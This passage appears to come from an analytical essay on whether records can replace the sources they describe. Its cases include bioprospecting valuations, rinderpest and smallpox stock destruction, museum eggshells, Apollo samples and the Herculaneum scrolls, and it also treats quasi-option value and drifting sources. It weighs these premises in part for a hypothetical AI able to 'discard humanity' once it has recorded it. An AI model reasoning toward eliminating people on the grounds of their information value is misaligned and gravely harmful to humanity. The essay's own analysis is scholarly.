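The catalogue of species for the whole planet is far from complete. In *The Earth BioGenome Project Phase II*, Blaxter, Lewin and colleagues (2025) put the number of named eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, at 1.67 million. They report a consensus that at least 10 million more exist, and say that taxonomists are describing new species at an accelerating rate. Collectors have found many of the named species only once. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't apply directly, because taxonomists look for unfamiliar organisms instead of sampling at random, but so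 many single sightings suggest that there are many rare species.

However, finding a new species doesn't always teach us much. Blaxter and colleagues found that fewer than 5 per cent of genera (groups of closely related species) contain half of all named species. The hawkweed genus alone has 5,524. The accumulation curve rises by the same amount for one more hawkweed as for the first known member of a new branch of life. If most undiscovered species are close relatives of known ones, an agent could keep finding them for centuries while learning mainly small facts, as a reader of Dębowski's Santa Fe process does.

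### Searching wild species for drugs

Economists have tried to price the next species by asking what it would be worth to a company looking for a drug. Suppose each species succeeds with probability p, a success is worth R and a test costs c. The company tests one species after another and stops at the first success. If it already has n species to test, one more will matter only if all n fail, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testing the extra species then gains pR − c on average. Adding it to the collection is therefore worth

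(pR − c)(1 − p)ⁿ.

*Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research* (Simpson, Sedjo and Reid, 1996) used this model to calculate an upper bound on the value of the marginal species, which was modest even under favourable assumptions. The calculation sets R at $450 million, c at $3,600 and n at 250,000 plant species. The table shows the resulting value of one more species in a single search.

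| Chance that a species succeeds | Gain from testing it, if all others fail | Chance that all others fail | Value of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 125,000 | $0 | 1 in 7 | $0 |
| 1 in 83,000 | $1,800 | 1 in 20 | $90 |
| 1 in 40,000 | $7,650 | 1 in 520 | $15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $41,400 | 1 in 72 billion | less than a millionth of a dollar |

Resources' *Biodiversity Prospecting* explains why the value of testing one more species is low whatever the chance of success. If species are unlikely to duplicate one another as sources of useful leads, leads must be so rare that any one species probably has none. If leads are common, another species can supply them.

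Simpson and colleagues chose a chance of about 1 in 83,000 because it gives the highest value for a species. They assumed that companies would carry out about ten such searches a year forever, and discounted future income at 10 per cent a year. Counting all these searches raises the value of a species from $90 to about $9,400. But saving one more hectare of forest saves only a small fraction of a species. In western Ecuador, the richest area they considered, that fraction was about 0.002, so the hectare was worth $21.

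The total value of a collection can be high even when its marginal value is low. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the whole collection of 250,000 species would be worth about $414 million to a single search, although the last species would add almost nothing. *The Price of Biodiversity*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies the same distinction to decisions about clearing another hectare of rainforest.

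In 2000, Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small reached a very different figure, estimating that a hectare in western Ecuador was worth $9,177, perhaps enough to pay for its conservation. They objected, in the abstract reprinted in Rausser's *Environmental and Resource Economics*, that the earlier model described research as brute-force testing unguided by scientific theory. Researchers who know which leads are most promising can test those first and avoid many wasted tests, which makes the promising leads more valuable.

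Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, checked this by changing the order of the tests and keeping Rausser and Small's other assumptions. The hectare was still worth $8,836 with a random order and $8,455 with the least promising leads first. Choosing a good order saves some testing costs, but about 93 per cent of the value came from the chance that a lead would succeed when all the others had failed, and that chance doesn't depend on the order.

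Nearly all of the gap between $21 and $9,177 came from other differences between the two studies:

| What Rausser and Small did differently | Effect on the value per hectare |
|---|---|
| Counted 39,605 species instead of 250,000 | × 12.5 |
| Assumed that species increase in proportion to area | × 4 |
| Assumed 26 searches a year instead of 10.5 | × 2.5 |
| Assumed lower testing costs | × 2.5 |
| Made a small error in discounting | × 1.1 |
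| Let some areas be more promising than others | × 1.2 |
| Tested the most promising areas first | × 1.04 |

Costello and Ward then looked for defensible parameter values in the scientific literature. Their average estimate for the most valuable area was $1.23 a hectare, or $14 if some species are known to be much more promising than others. The most favourable combination of assumptions gave $300 a hectare. So premise 2 seems to hold for ecosystems for a company looking for drugs.

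The steep fall comes from the model's assumption that a second success is worthless, not from a shortage of compounds in the forest. If every new drug were worth as much as the first, another species would be worth pR − c however many the company had already tested. An agent with more questions to answer would also value each hectare more highly. In the model, a thousand times as many independent searches make a hectare worth a thousand times as much.

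The largest factor in the table shows how much a source's value depends on what else is available. Rausser and Small left out species outside the areas they studied, so each species they counted was more likely to be needed. Costello and Ward calculated that if extinctions left only 62,500 plant species, the average value of the richest land would rise from $1.23 to $700 a hectare. An owner who cleared every hectare because each was worth little would lose a valuable collection, as with the family's two redundant trees.

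An agent could also discard most of an ecosystem and keep the rest. Simpson and colleagues assumed that the number of species grows as the fourth root of the area. Under that assumption, keeping a tenth of a forest would save 56 per cent of its species, and keeping a hundredth would save 32 per cent. The agent would lose even less information if it thoroughly recorded the other species before clearing the land.

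### Known compounds and new ones

Companies that kept screening soil bacteria for antibiotics in the same way found mostly known compounds, and had to develop methods for recognising them early. This happened because a few antibiotics are very common in these bacteria, while many others are rare. Actinomycetes, a group of mostly soil-dwelling bacteria, produce many of the antibiotics used in medicine. The microbiologist Richard Baltz estimated in the 2000s that about one in ten actinomycetes makes streptothricin and one in a hundred makes streptomycin, while far fewer than one in a million makes daptomycin. A laboratory that tested them at random would find streptothricin more than 100,000 times for each time it found daptomycin.

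In 2017, Cameron Pye and colleagues analysed published compounds from microbes and marine organisms. They found that most recent ones resembled known compounds, but that researchers were still finding appreciable numbers with no structural precedent. The share of finds that are structurally new can fall without the supply running out, especially if researchers examine more samples each year.

Bacterial genomes suggest that the remaining supply is large. In 2022 Athina Gavriilidou and colleagues searched about 170,000 genomes for groups of genes that probably make such compounds, and estimated that chemists had characterised only about 3 per cent of the compounds these genomes could encode. Many of the rest may be variations on known ones, and chemists can't tell from a group of genes what its product would do in a patient.

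Changing the method can make an apparently exhausted source productive again. In 2025, researchers led by Gerry Wright reported a new class of antibiotic, lariocidin, from soil in an Ontario garden. They had let the bacteria grow for about a year so that slow-growing species had time to appear. An agent that stopped testing garden soil after a few million quick tests would have missed lariocidin, but with a stored living sample it could have tried the slower method later without keeping the garden.

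### How much of life biologists have sequenced

The Earth BioGenome Project is a network of research groups that aims to produce a reference genome, an accurate and nearly complete DNA sequence, for every named eukaryote. Its affiliated groups had released 2,000 by the end of 2024. The project's *EBP Dashboard* now shows 6,619 public genomes that meet the project's standards, up from a comparable total of about 3,500 in September 2024. Affiliated groups produced more than half of the 6,619.

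Even if each of the 6,619 genomes belongs to a different species, they cover only about 0.4 per cent of named eukaryotes. The Earth BioGenome Project's *Creating a new foundation for biology* describes the project as approaching 10,000 reference genomes in its first phase. That doesn't match the dashboard, but even 10,000 would cover only 0.6 per cent.

The project is sequencing species in an efficient order. The first phase concentrates on covering different families, since two species from different families usually have less in common than two from the same one. *Generating eukaryotic reference genome assemblies* (Howe, Agius and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project is now scaling up to a second phase, which will cover 150,000 species from half of the known genera. The remaining named species come last. If a genome's value depends on how different it is from those already sequenced,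 the value of each additional genome should fall faster in this order than with random sampling.

The cost per genome should fall too. Blaxter and colleagues estimated $26,500 for the first phase, $6,100 for the second and $1,900 for the third, for a total of $3.9 billion across all 1.67 million species. Most of the saving comes from sequencing and analysis, whose cost should fall from $25,000 to about $1,300. The cost of collecting a species should only halve, from $1,000 to about $500, because the later species are harder to find.

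Progress in genome sequencing varies widely between groups of organisms. Cowing's *Tree of Life Program Targets Publication Of 200 Genome Notes Per Month* (2026) reports that a British and Irish project has published notes on more than 1,900 genomes, out of about 30,000 species that collectors could expect to find in Britain and Ireland. The rest would take 78 years at the project's previous rate of about 30 notes a month, or about 12 years at its new target of 200. In KU News' *KU team plans US network for high-quality reference genome sequencing*, the biologist Nico Franz says that bees have 100 to 200 reference genomes for more than 21,000 known species. Most of the fungal kingdom remains unexplored, according to the Earlham Institute's *New global analysis reveals huge gaps in fungal genomics* (2026).

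The easiest species to sequence are common, widespread and large. Blaxter and colleagues estimate that for about half of living species, a single specimen provides less than a billionth of a gram of DNA, far too little for many current methods. They consider many rare species practically impossible to collect, and some may already be extinct. So biologists could sequence most of the species on the list and still have a poor sample of small or rare organisms.

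New genomes can still change what biologists believe about groups they know well. In 2026 researchers compared high-quality genomes from 103 bat species, 42 of them newly assembled, and revised the bat family tree as a result. The genomes covered all 21 bat families, so sequencing another species from each family is unlikely to change the tree as much.

### What models learn from more species

A protein language model learns to predict the amino acids in natural proteins, much as a text model learns to predict words. If the species biologists have already sampled contained nearly all the regularities in proteins, sequences from new species would hardly improve such a model.

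Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, compared 14 models trained on yearly snapshots of a public protein database from 2011 to 2024. They used 213 sets of laboratory measurements to test how well each model ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. Performance fell between the 2018 and 2021 models, although the database gained about a billion sequences in that time. The newer sequences also increasingly resembled older ones, so the database was growing faster than its diversity.

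Results were better for proteins with many known relatives. For beta-lactamase, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to some antibiotics, the correlation between predictions and measurements rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6. For proteins with few known relatives, later models improved less or got worse. Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not saturated. But there was only one training run for each year's data, so some of the rises and falls could be due to chance.

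Laboratory measurements helped much more than extra sequences. The best sequence-only model had an average correlation of 0.38. Adding a simple regression trained on a tenth of the measurements for each protein raised the average to 0.52. The comparison favours the regression, because its training data sometimes included other mutations at the positions it was tested on. Even so, an agent might learn more by experimenting on proteins it already has than by collecting a million more.

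Deliberately seeking diversity seems to help a little. In *The Dayhoff Atlas*, Yang, Alamdari and colleagues added sequences from soil, oceans and other environments to a standard database, including sequences from microbes that nobody has grown in a laboratory. The combined collection had 16 times as many sequences. They then used models of the same size to design proteins and tested whether bacteria could produce them. Bacteria produced 27.6 per cent of the designs from a model trained on the standard database and 34.5 per cent of those from a model trained on the larger collection.

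A third model did better still, at 51.7 per cent. Its training data included artificial sequences designed to fit about 240,000 computer-generated protein structures, many with shapes unknown in nature. This supports premise 3, since the invented data were more useful than a much larger sample of natural diversity. But a protein can be produced and still not be useful, and the methods for generating the artificial data depended on what researchers had learned from natural proteins.

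Studies of genome models suggest that it matters which species are added to the training data. *GENEB* (2026) compares 40 models on tasks that mostly concern organisms with complex cells. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, models trained on many species scored on average only 0.018 higher than similar models trained on human DNA alone. Models trained on a broad mixture that included complex organisms beat one trained mainly on microbes by 0.084. By contrast, *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* describes a model trained on environmental DNA that predicted gene functions and the effects of mutations better than models trained on narrower collections. An agent interested only in human genes would soon learn little from another bacterium, but one interested in what genes can do might learn much more.

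Existing records make some new finds partly predictable. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tested Anthropic's latest Claude models on 56 proteins that researchers first published in August 2026, after the models' training. None matched a previously known relative at half or more of its amino acids. The models still predicted the next amino acid better in these proteins than in shuffled versions of them. They had therefore learned regularities that extended to proteins they had never seen, although this doesn't show how much the models could still learn from those proteins.

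Better methods can also get more from the same records. Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, trained models repeatedly on the same DNA sequences and adjusted the training to avoid memorisation. Their method matched a baseline given up to 24 times as much unique data. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* reports that larger models can design workable proteins from a much wider range of families. An agent that improved its methods in these ways would need fewer new species to reach a given level of performance.

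An agent that has stored a protein's sequence can usually make the protein in a laboratory and measure what it does without keeping the species it came from. But most named species do not yet have a reference genome, so an agent that followed the argument today would still have to do nearly all of its sampling before it could discard anything.

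## Why a record may not replace the original

Premise 3 is that records, simulations or other sources can supply nearly everything an agent could still learn from a thoroughly studied source. A written or digital record is usually the cheapest of these substitutes to keep. But it contains only what its makers chose to measure, in as much detail as their instruments allowed, and later researchers may want to know something else.

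### Rinderpest: sequence, then destroy

The clearest real case of studying a source and then discarding it concerns rinderpest, a viral disease that killed 80 to 90 per cent of the cattle in herds with no immunity. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health declared it eradicated in 2011, but 44 laboratories in 35 countries were still keeping material that contained the virus (Budke, Simmons and colleagues, 2022, *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication*). In 2015 the two organisations started a project called Sequence and Destroy, in which laboratories would read the full genetic sequence of each virus, put it in a public database and then destroy the samples.

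The Pirbright Institute, a British centre for research on livestock diseases, had the oldest and largest archive of rinderpest virus samples. Its *Pirbright destroys final rinderpest virus samples* (2019) describes how its scientists destroyed the last of these stocks on 14 June 2019. By then they had destroyed more than 2,500 samples, some from the 1950s. The project kept only a minimal number of reference samples.

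In *Full genome sequencing of archived wild type and vaccine rinderpest virus isolates*, King, Rajko-Nenow and colleagues (2020) explain that they thought the sequences would be enough because scientists could use them to trace the origin of a new outbreak, study how the virus had evolved, and recreate any of the viruses if needed. The archive contained 51 different wild viruses. Each genome has fewer than 16,000 letters, and each letter takes two bits to store, so all 51 would fit in about 200 kilobytes, less than most phone photographs.

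Researchers kept learning from the sequences, as premise 3 predicts. The Pirbright Institute later reported that the African viruses formed one varied family, not two as scientists had thought, which suggests that rinderpest entered sub-Saharan Africa only once.

A sequence doesn't show how ill an animal became. One group of Middle Eastern viruses shared distinctive genetic changes, and the researchers could connect these with unusually severe disease only because somebody had recorded what happened to the infected animals. King and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had studied most of the archive's viruses in detail. Budke and colleagues describe a finding, made after eradication, that vaccinating cattle against a related disease of sheep and goats does not protect them from rinderpest. This would have been hard to learn from sequences alone, and it led the authorities to maintain and even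 expand their reserves of rinderpest vaccine.

The main cost of keeping the virus was the risk of an escape, and freezer space was a small part. FAO estimates that eradication saves Africa alone $920 million a year. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an escape that wiped out one year's savings would mean an expected loss of $920,000 a year. Some laboratories also got very little in return for that risk. When Budke and colleagues interviewed the directors of institutes that kept the virus, several didn't know exactly what their stocks contained.

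Even in the case of rinderpest, people have not finished discarding the source. By 2021 only 14 institutes still had rinderpest material, and WOAH put the number at twelve in an article about its 2025 assembly. WOAH's draft resolution for the following year's assembly, *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026), counts only vaccines, vaccine strains and materials for making vaccines as essential, and says that laboratories should destroy the rest. It would also allow six facilities, including Pirbright, to store other rinderpest material for three more years.

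### Smallpox: decades of postponement

The World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed the eradication of smallpox in 1980. By the mid-1980s it had gathered all known stocks of the virus in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Its member states have debated destroying these stocks ever since, as WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) and the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) recount.

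| Year | Recommendation or decision |
|---|---|
| 1990 | WHO's expert committee recommends destruction by the end of 1993 |
| 1994 | The committee proposes 30 June 1995 |
| 1996 | The World Health Assembly recommends 30 June 1999, subject to a further vote |
| 1999 | The Assembly delays destruction until 2002 |
| 2002 | The Assembly allows the laboratories to keep the virus until research goals are met |
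| 2011 | The Assembly reaffirms that they should destroy it, but sets no date |
| 2024 | The Assembly endorses keeping it |

When WHO surveyed its 191 member states in 1998, 74 of the 79 that replied wanted to destroy the stocks of smallpox virus. Of the experts who advised WHO the following January, five wanted destruction that June, two wanted it eventually, and two wanted to keep the virus in case it yielded valuable information. Some of the others agreed that it might, but were more worried about a release. The disagreement was therefore largely about the risk of keeping the virus, since people on both sides accepted that they could still learn something from it.

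Predictions about what the smallpox virus would teach scientists were not very reliable. Kreeger reports in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* that in 1994 some supporters of keeping the virus hoped its genome would help fight HIV. The benefits governments now mention concern mpox, a related disease that spread around the world in 2022. WHO reported in 2025 that member states credited smallpox research with benefits in the mpox emergencies, and the National Academies note that most mpox treatments exist because of investment in smallpox treatments. This only moderately supports keeping the virus, because much of that research didn't need live smallpox virus, and trials in 2024 found that the main antiviral drug, tecovirimat, did not make mpox lesions heal faster.

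How useful live smallpox virus still is depends on the research question. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), most of WHO's advisers saw no need for it in developing safer vaccines, beyond studies that WHO had already approved. They were divided about whether diagnostic tests required it, and most thought that developers of antiviral drugs still needed it.

Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, summarises the case for destroying the remaining smallpox stocks. Researchers already have the full genome and much other data, manufacturers can make vaccines without the virus, and a 2010 review for WHO concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. People who want to keep the stocks reply that other stocks may exist. In 2014 staff at a laboratory in Maryland found forgotten vials, six of which contained live virus, including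 a previously unknown strain. Scientists sequenced all six and then destroyed them in front of WHO observers. They treated the new strain as Pirbright had treated its rinderpest, while the official smallpox collections were kept.

The National Academies also point out that, because of advances in DNA synthesis, destroying every collection would no longer guarantee that smallpox could never return. The same advances make the loss of information less final, although WHO prohibits any attempt to produce live smallpox virus from DNA.

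WHO's advisory committee currently advises keeping variola, the smallpox virus, for research on smallpox and mpox, and the World Health Assembly will review this by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The United States left WHO in January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), but WHO inspectors still visited the American laboratory that April and found nothing that needed immediate correction.

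Scientists have genome sequences for both viruses, so the quality of the record doesn't explain why the two policies differ. Veterinary authorities had a vaccine good enough to eradicate rinderpest, and few questions left that required the live virus. Health authorities still want better treatments for smallpox, and most of their advisers think developing them requires the live virus.

### Eggshells, Moon rock and charred scrolls

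Some originals have proved useful for reasons nobody had in mind when deciding to keep them. In the 1950s the British naturalist Derek Ratcliffe kept finding broken eggs in the nests of peregrine falcons. In the 1960s he compared recent shells with old ones from museums and private collectors, who had been gathering peregrine eggs for generations. Collectors empty an egg through a small hole, which makes the shell's thickness awkward to measure, so Ratcliffe divided the shell's weight by the egg's length times its breadth. In 1967 he reported that this index had fallen by about a fifth in the late 1940s, just after the insecticide DDT came into wide use. Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson found similar thinning in American eggs the following year.

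A collector's label typically gives the species, date, place and number of eggs in the nest. If museums had photographed the eggs, copied the labels and thrown the shells away, Ratcliffe would have had no weights to compare. Even a catalogue of weights would not have helped David Peakall, who in the 1970s tested the dried membranes inside eggs from 1948 and found DDE, the substance DDT breaks down into. In 1998 Rhys Green used museum eggs to show that British thrushes' shells had been getting thinner since the mid-nineteenth century, long before DDT, so something else must have caused the early thinning.

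NASA left some Apollo samples unopened so that future scientists could examine them with better instruments. One was a tube of soil that the Apollo 17 astronauts collected in December 1972. They sealed its lower half in a vacuum container on the Moon, and NASA opened the container in 2022. Scientists first scanned the tube with X-rays to see the layers before disturbing them. In 2025, James Dottin and colleagues reported that volcanic material from the tube contained sulphur with an unexpected mixture of isotopes. They used a technique for analysing tiny grains that was not available in 1972.

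Samples that NASA had opened earlier show how an instrument's limits can make a record misleading. For decades geologists believed the Moon was almost completely dry. Their best methods couldn't detect less than about 50 parts of water per million. In 2008 Alberto Saal and colleagues, who could detect 5 parts per million, found up to 46 in beads of volcanic glass from the Apollo missions. A careful record from the 1970s would have listed the water in those beads as zero. If NASA had thrown the beads away, someone could still have collected more from the Moon, at great expense, but nobody could replace peregrine eggs from 1930.

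When Vesuvius buried the Roman town of Herculaneum in AD 79, the heat turned hundreds of papyrus rolls to charcoal. After workmen found them in the 1750s, scholars forced many of them open. In one method, they cut a roll lengthwise, had a draughtsman copy the visible text, and then destroyed that layer by scraping it off to reach the next. Most of the draughtsmen couldn't read Greek, and where a drawing of a scraped layer contains a doubtful letter, no original survives to check it against.

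Scholars can now read scrolls that earlier generations left closed. In June, the Vesuvius Challenge (2026), a competition to read the Herculaneum scrolls, announced that its participants had unrolled and read an entire scroll on a computer without physically opening it. Archaeology Magazine's *Entire Carbonized Herculaneum Scroll Virtually Unwrapped* (2026) explains that they traced the rolled-up surface through a CT scan and used AI to find the ink, revealing 20 columns of text on nearly five feet of papyrus. Scientific American quotes the competition's main sponsor as saying that they had recovered "nearly all the text".

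The same announcement included 70 columns of a work on vices by the philosopher Philodemus, and about 140 columns from a roll that researchers had unwrapped in the previous 24 hours (Marianas Variety, *Complete text of carbonized Herculaneum scroll unlocked for first time*). In another roll, researchers found the title of the eighth book of Philodemus's *On Gods*, according to the University of Kentucky. Most of the library is still unread. The Vesuvius Challenge is offering a million dollars for reading another complete scroll by next June with no more than eight hours of human input (*A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027*).

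In the 1750s, the most careful record of an unopened roll would have given its size, its weight and a sketch of what looked like a lump of charcoal, but none of the text. When researchers scanned two rolls in 2009, they could see the layers but not the ink, because ink and papyrus were both mostly carbon. In 2023, competitors trained AI models to find ink in scans from 2019, which showed that those scans contained text their makers couldn't see. ASNT, an engineering society for non-destructive testing, reports that a better imaging method has since made the ink directly visible. Researchers needed the original rolls to make the better scans, but they could have read some of the text from the 2019 scans even if the rolls had burned in 2020.

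These are famous successes, so they are poor evidence of how often keeping an original turns out to be useful. A 2023 survey counted 1.1 billion objects in 73 large natural history museums. Most of these objects will probably never be needed to answer a question that their labels can't, but a curator can't tell in advance which ones will be.

### Quasi-option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that this kind of ignorance can be a reason to wait. Suppose one choice is irreversible, the other is not, and the agent will soon know more about which is better. An agent that works out the average outcome of each and commits itself now will choose the irreversible one too often. Arrow and Fisher called the missing term *quasi-option value*. For a source, it is

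the value of keeping the source now, if the agent can respond to what it learns − the value of keeping it now, if the agent cannot.

Suppose a new disease is spreading through orchards in the next county. The family with the old apple tree think there is a one-in-ten chance that it will reach them by next spring. If it does, they will want to know whether apple trees in their soil can survive it, and they can find out only by watching the old tree for a second year. The answer would be worth 30 to them. Keeping the tree means going without the shed, which would be worth 2 a year to them.

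| Plan | Disease arrives (1 in 10) | Disease doesn't arrive (9 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the tree down now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it for two years, whatever happens | +26 | −4 | −1 |
| Keep it for one year, then decide | +26 | −2 | +0.8 |

The tree's expected use is 3 and keeping it for two years costs 4, so if the family had to decide today, they should cut it down. But they can wait until spring and pay for the second year only if the disease has arrived. Keeping the tree for now is therefore the best plan, with an expected net value of 0.8, although nine times out of ten they will wish they had built the shed sooner. The quasi-option value is 0.8 − (−1), or 1.8, which is the second year's cost multiplied by the nine-in-ten chance of saving it.

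Quasi-option value doesn't always justify waiting. If the chance of the disease arriving were below one in 14, the family should cut the tree down straight away. A good record makes cutting more likely to be the right choice, because only questions that the family can't answer from the record are a reason to wait. If they could answer the question from the notebook and pressed leaves nine times in ten, the chance of needing the tree itself would fall to one in 100, and waiting would lose them 1.7 on average.

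They can repeat the calculation every year, and should keep the tree only as long as new questions that require it turn up often enough. So the argument can justify keeping a source for a very long time, but only through a series of postponements, much like those for smallpox.

Destroying the smallpox virus is irreversible, but an escape might be too. Governments can always destroy the virus next year, but they might be unable to contain it if it escaped in the meantime. The chance of an escape before the next review therefore counts against waiting. For rinderpest, the sequences also reduced the value of waiting, because scientists lose less by destroying a virus they can recreate.

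### A much better observer

The egg collectors, the geologists of the 1970s and the draughtsmen of Herculaneum all had poor instruments. An AI that could discard humanity would presumably have far better ones. It might routinely record every shell's thickness and chemistry. It would not need to foresee a question about pesticides if the record were detailed enough for someone to find the answer later, as competitors did with the 2019 scans.

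This is a good reply, especially for small objects that don't change, but even for those it has a practical limit. A peregrine's eggshell fits in an egg cup but contains roughly 10²³ atoms. At one byte per atom, a list of them would take about as much storage as all the digital data people create in a year. The agent could compress the list a great deal because the shell's crystals are regular, and hardly any question would need so much detail. But the more detail the agent wants, the more sensible it becomes to store a piece of the original instead of a description.

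The cases in this section are better evidence for keeping physical samples than for keeping whole sources. Ratcliffe needed drawers of old eggshells, which would have been just as useful if the peregrine had already died out. AI developers prevent model collapse by keeping the original human text, without needing its authors. An agent could freeze tissue from every species in a forest, store some soil, and then clear the forest.

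The agent could also test its record before discarding the source, by thinking of new questions, answering them from the record, and checking the answers against the source. If the record failed on 1 per cent of questions, the agent would have only a 5 per cent chance of answering 300 of them correctly in a row. A perfect score on 300 questions would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the failure rate was below 1 per cent.

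The agent can test only questions that it has thought of. A geologist in 1975 who compared a record of the Apollo glass with the glass itself, using the same instruments, would have found no water in either. Knowing how quickly the gains from further sampling fall would not help either. Mammen's 1/n rate, for example, applies to increasingly fine questions about the kind of data the agent already collects, whereas nobody in 1948 was looking for DDE. An observer whose instruments were close to the limits of physics would be much less likely to make this kind of mistake, because no later instrument could reveal much more about the same object.

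### What a record of a forest or a society would need

Even perfect instruments can record only what is there when the agent uses them. This matters more for a forest or a society than for an eggshell. The eggshell will be much the same tomorrow, but much of what an agent could learn about a forest or a society concerns what it does over time.

A complete inventory of a forest, with the genome and position of every organism, would still leave out most of their interactions. A thousand species make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Most of these don't interact in any important way, but the agent would have to find out which ones do, and some interact only during a drought or an outbreak of disease. It would need to watch for years, or understand the organisms well enough to work out their behaviour from their bodies. Records of people can also leave out relationships. The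 Fragile Families study had nearly 13,000 entries about each child, but they didn't include the elderly neighbour who may have helped Lola do better than predicted.

Some behaviour is also missing from genomes and tissue samples because animals learn it from one another. Brett Jesmer and colleagues studied bighorn sheep that wildlife managers had moved to places where the species had died out. In 2018 they reported that fewer than 9 per cent of newly moved sheep migrated with the seasons, compared with at least 65 per cent in long-established herds, and that new herds took decades to develop the habit. An agent that bred bighorn sheep from frozen cells would get animals that didn't know where to migrate. To preserve that knowledge, it would have to track the herds, or scan the animals' brains and know how to read memories from the scans. Human societies depend far more on learning, and much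 of what a midwife or a mechanic knows has never been written down.

The hardest thing to record is how a source would respond to something that has never happened to it. Between 2001 and 2003, Karen Kidd and colleagues added traces of the synthetic oestrogen used in contraceptive pills to a small Canadian lake, and its fathead minnows almost disappeared. No earlier record of the lake, however detailed, could have contained that result, because the minnows had never encountered the hormone. An agent could not record every such response in advance, because just 20 treatments, each applied or not, give more than a million combinations, and each experiment would change the lake before the next.

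Keeping the lake wouldn't let the agent run all those experiments either, but the agent could run the few that turned out to matter, once it knew which they were. With only the record, it would have to simulate the lake's response. Someone in 2001 with a good enough understanding of hormones, minnows and food webs might have predicted the collapse, but Kidd and her colleagues needed a real lake to discover it.

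## Sources that keep changing, and whether a simulation could replace them

Most of the calculations so far concern a source that stays the same, so an agent that has learned something about it never has to learn it again. But forests, languages and societies keep changing, so an agent's old observations of them go out of date. Musk's case for keeping people depends on such changes.

### A quantity that drifts

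Suppose the soil in the family's orchard changes at random, so that the amount of fruit an apple tree can bear there moves up or down each year by a step with a variance of 1. The family estimate this amount from the old tree's crop, which also varies with the weather, and this noise has a variance of 1 too. Let P be the variance of their uncertainty just before they see a crop. The crop reduces it to P/(P + 1), and the next change in the soil adds 1. Their uncertainty settles into a repeating cycle when

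P = P/(P + 1) + 1.

This simplifies to P² = P + 1, whose positive solution is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Each crop then cuts the variance from 1.618 to 0.618, and within a year it rises back to 1.618, so with squared-error loss the thousandth crop is worth as much as the tenth.

Once the cycle has settled, each observation removes as much uncertainty as changes in the soil have added since the last one. If the soil changes slowly, the gain at first falls almost as fast as it would for a fixed source, then levels off at a low value. The table assumes an initial variance of 1 in each case.

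| Observation | Gain, no drift | Gain, step variance 0.01 | Gain, step variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2nd | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.9 |
| 5th | 0.033 | 0.040 | 1.0 |
| 10th | 0.009 | 0.016 | 1.0 |
| 100th | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 1.0 |

Drifting sources are therefore an exception to premise 2, but that alone doesn't justify keeping them. Suppose the soil stays the same and the old tree's health drifts instead. The family will always have something to learn about its health, but they need to know it only while they have the tree. If the soil drifts, studying the old tree can help them decide what to plant next, but so could studying any younger apple tree in the same ground.

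What an agent learns may also go out of date too quickly to be useful. If the family miss one crop in the settled cycle, their expected loss is higher by 1 that year, about 0.11 the next and 0.015 the year after.

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an extreme example. A player chooses one of two coins to toss each turn and wins a dollar for heads. The player knows that one coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time. The other comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. Each turn, there is a 99 per cent chance that another coin from the bag replaces it. A single toss reveals which kind of coin it is, but it will probably be replaced by the next turn. The best strategy is never to toss the bag coin, which earns 99 cents a turn on average. Thompson sampling, a standard method of deciding when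 to explore, keeps trying the bag coin and earns at most 75 cents.

If the bag coin were replaced only once in a thousand turns, it would be well worth trying. A head would then be followed by about 2,000 more on average, each worth a cent more than a toss of the other coin. Changes in a source are most useful to an agent when they are slow enough for it to act on what it learns.

### Novelty and learnability

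An agent has more reason to keep a source that continues to produce new regularities. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a source as *open-ended* for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the source's Tth output after seeing the first t.

- The source is *novel* if, for every t and every T after it, there is an output later than T with a larger expected error. An observer who stopped learning at any point would keep encountering outputs that were harder to predict.
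- The source is *learnable* if L(t, T) falls as t rises. Watching for longer always helps the observer to predict any given later output.

White noise on an untuned television fails the novelty test. Once an observer has learned that every pattern of dots is equally likely, later patterns are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone kept switching to new, unrelated channels, the pictures would remain novel but would not be learnable, because the old channels would not help the observer predict the new ones.

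A game has nothing novel left for an observer who has solved it. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows the perfect strategy for Go and judges programs by how well they play against that strategy. No version of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, would surprise this oracle. Human experts, however, can learn from successive versions and still encounter stronger ones, while an average player eventually finds the play too strange to learn from.

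Weather in a stable climate is learnable, since today's conditions help to predict tomorrow's. Forecasts get worse the further ahead they extend, but only up to about two weeks. Beyond that, they are roughly as good as seasonal averages, so the weather gets no harder to predict. If the climate itself changed, the weather could stay novel for as long as the change continued.

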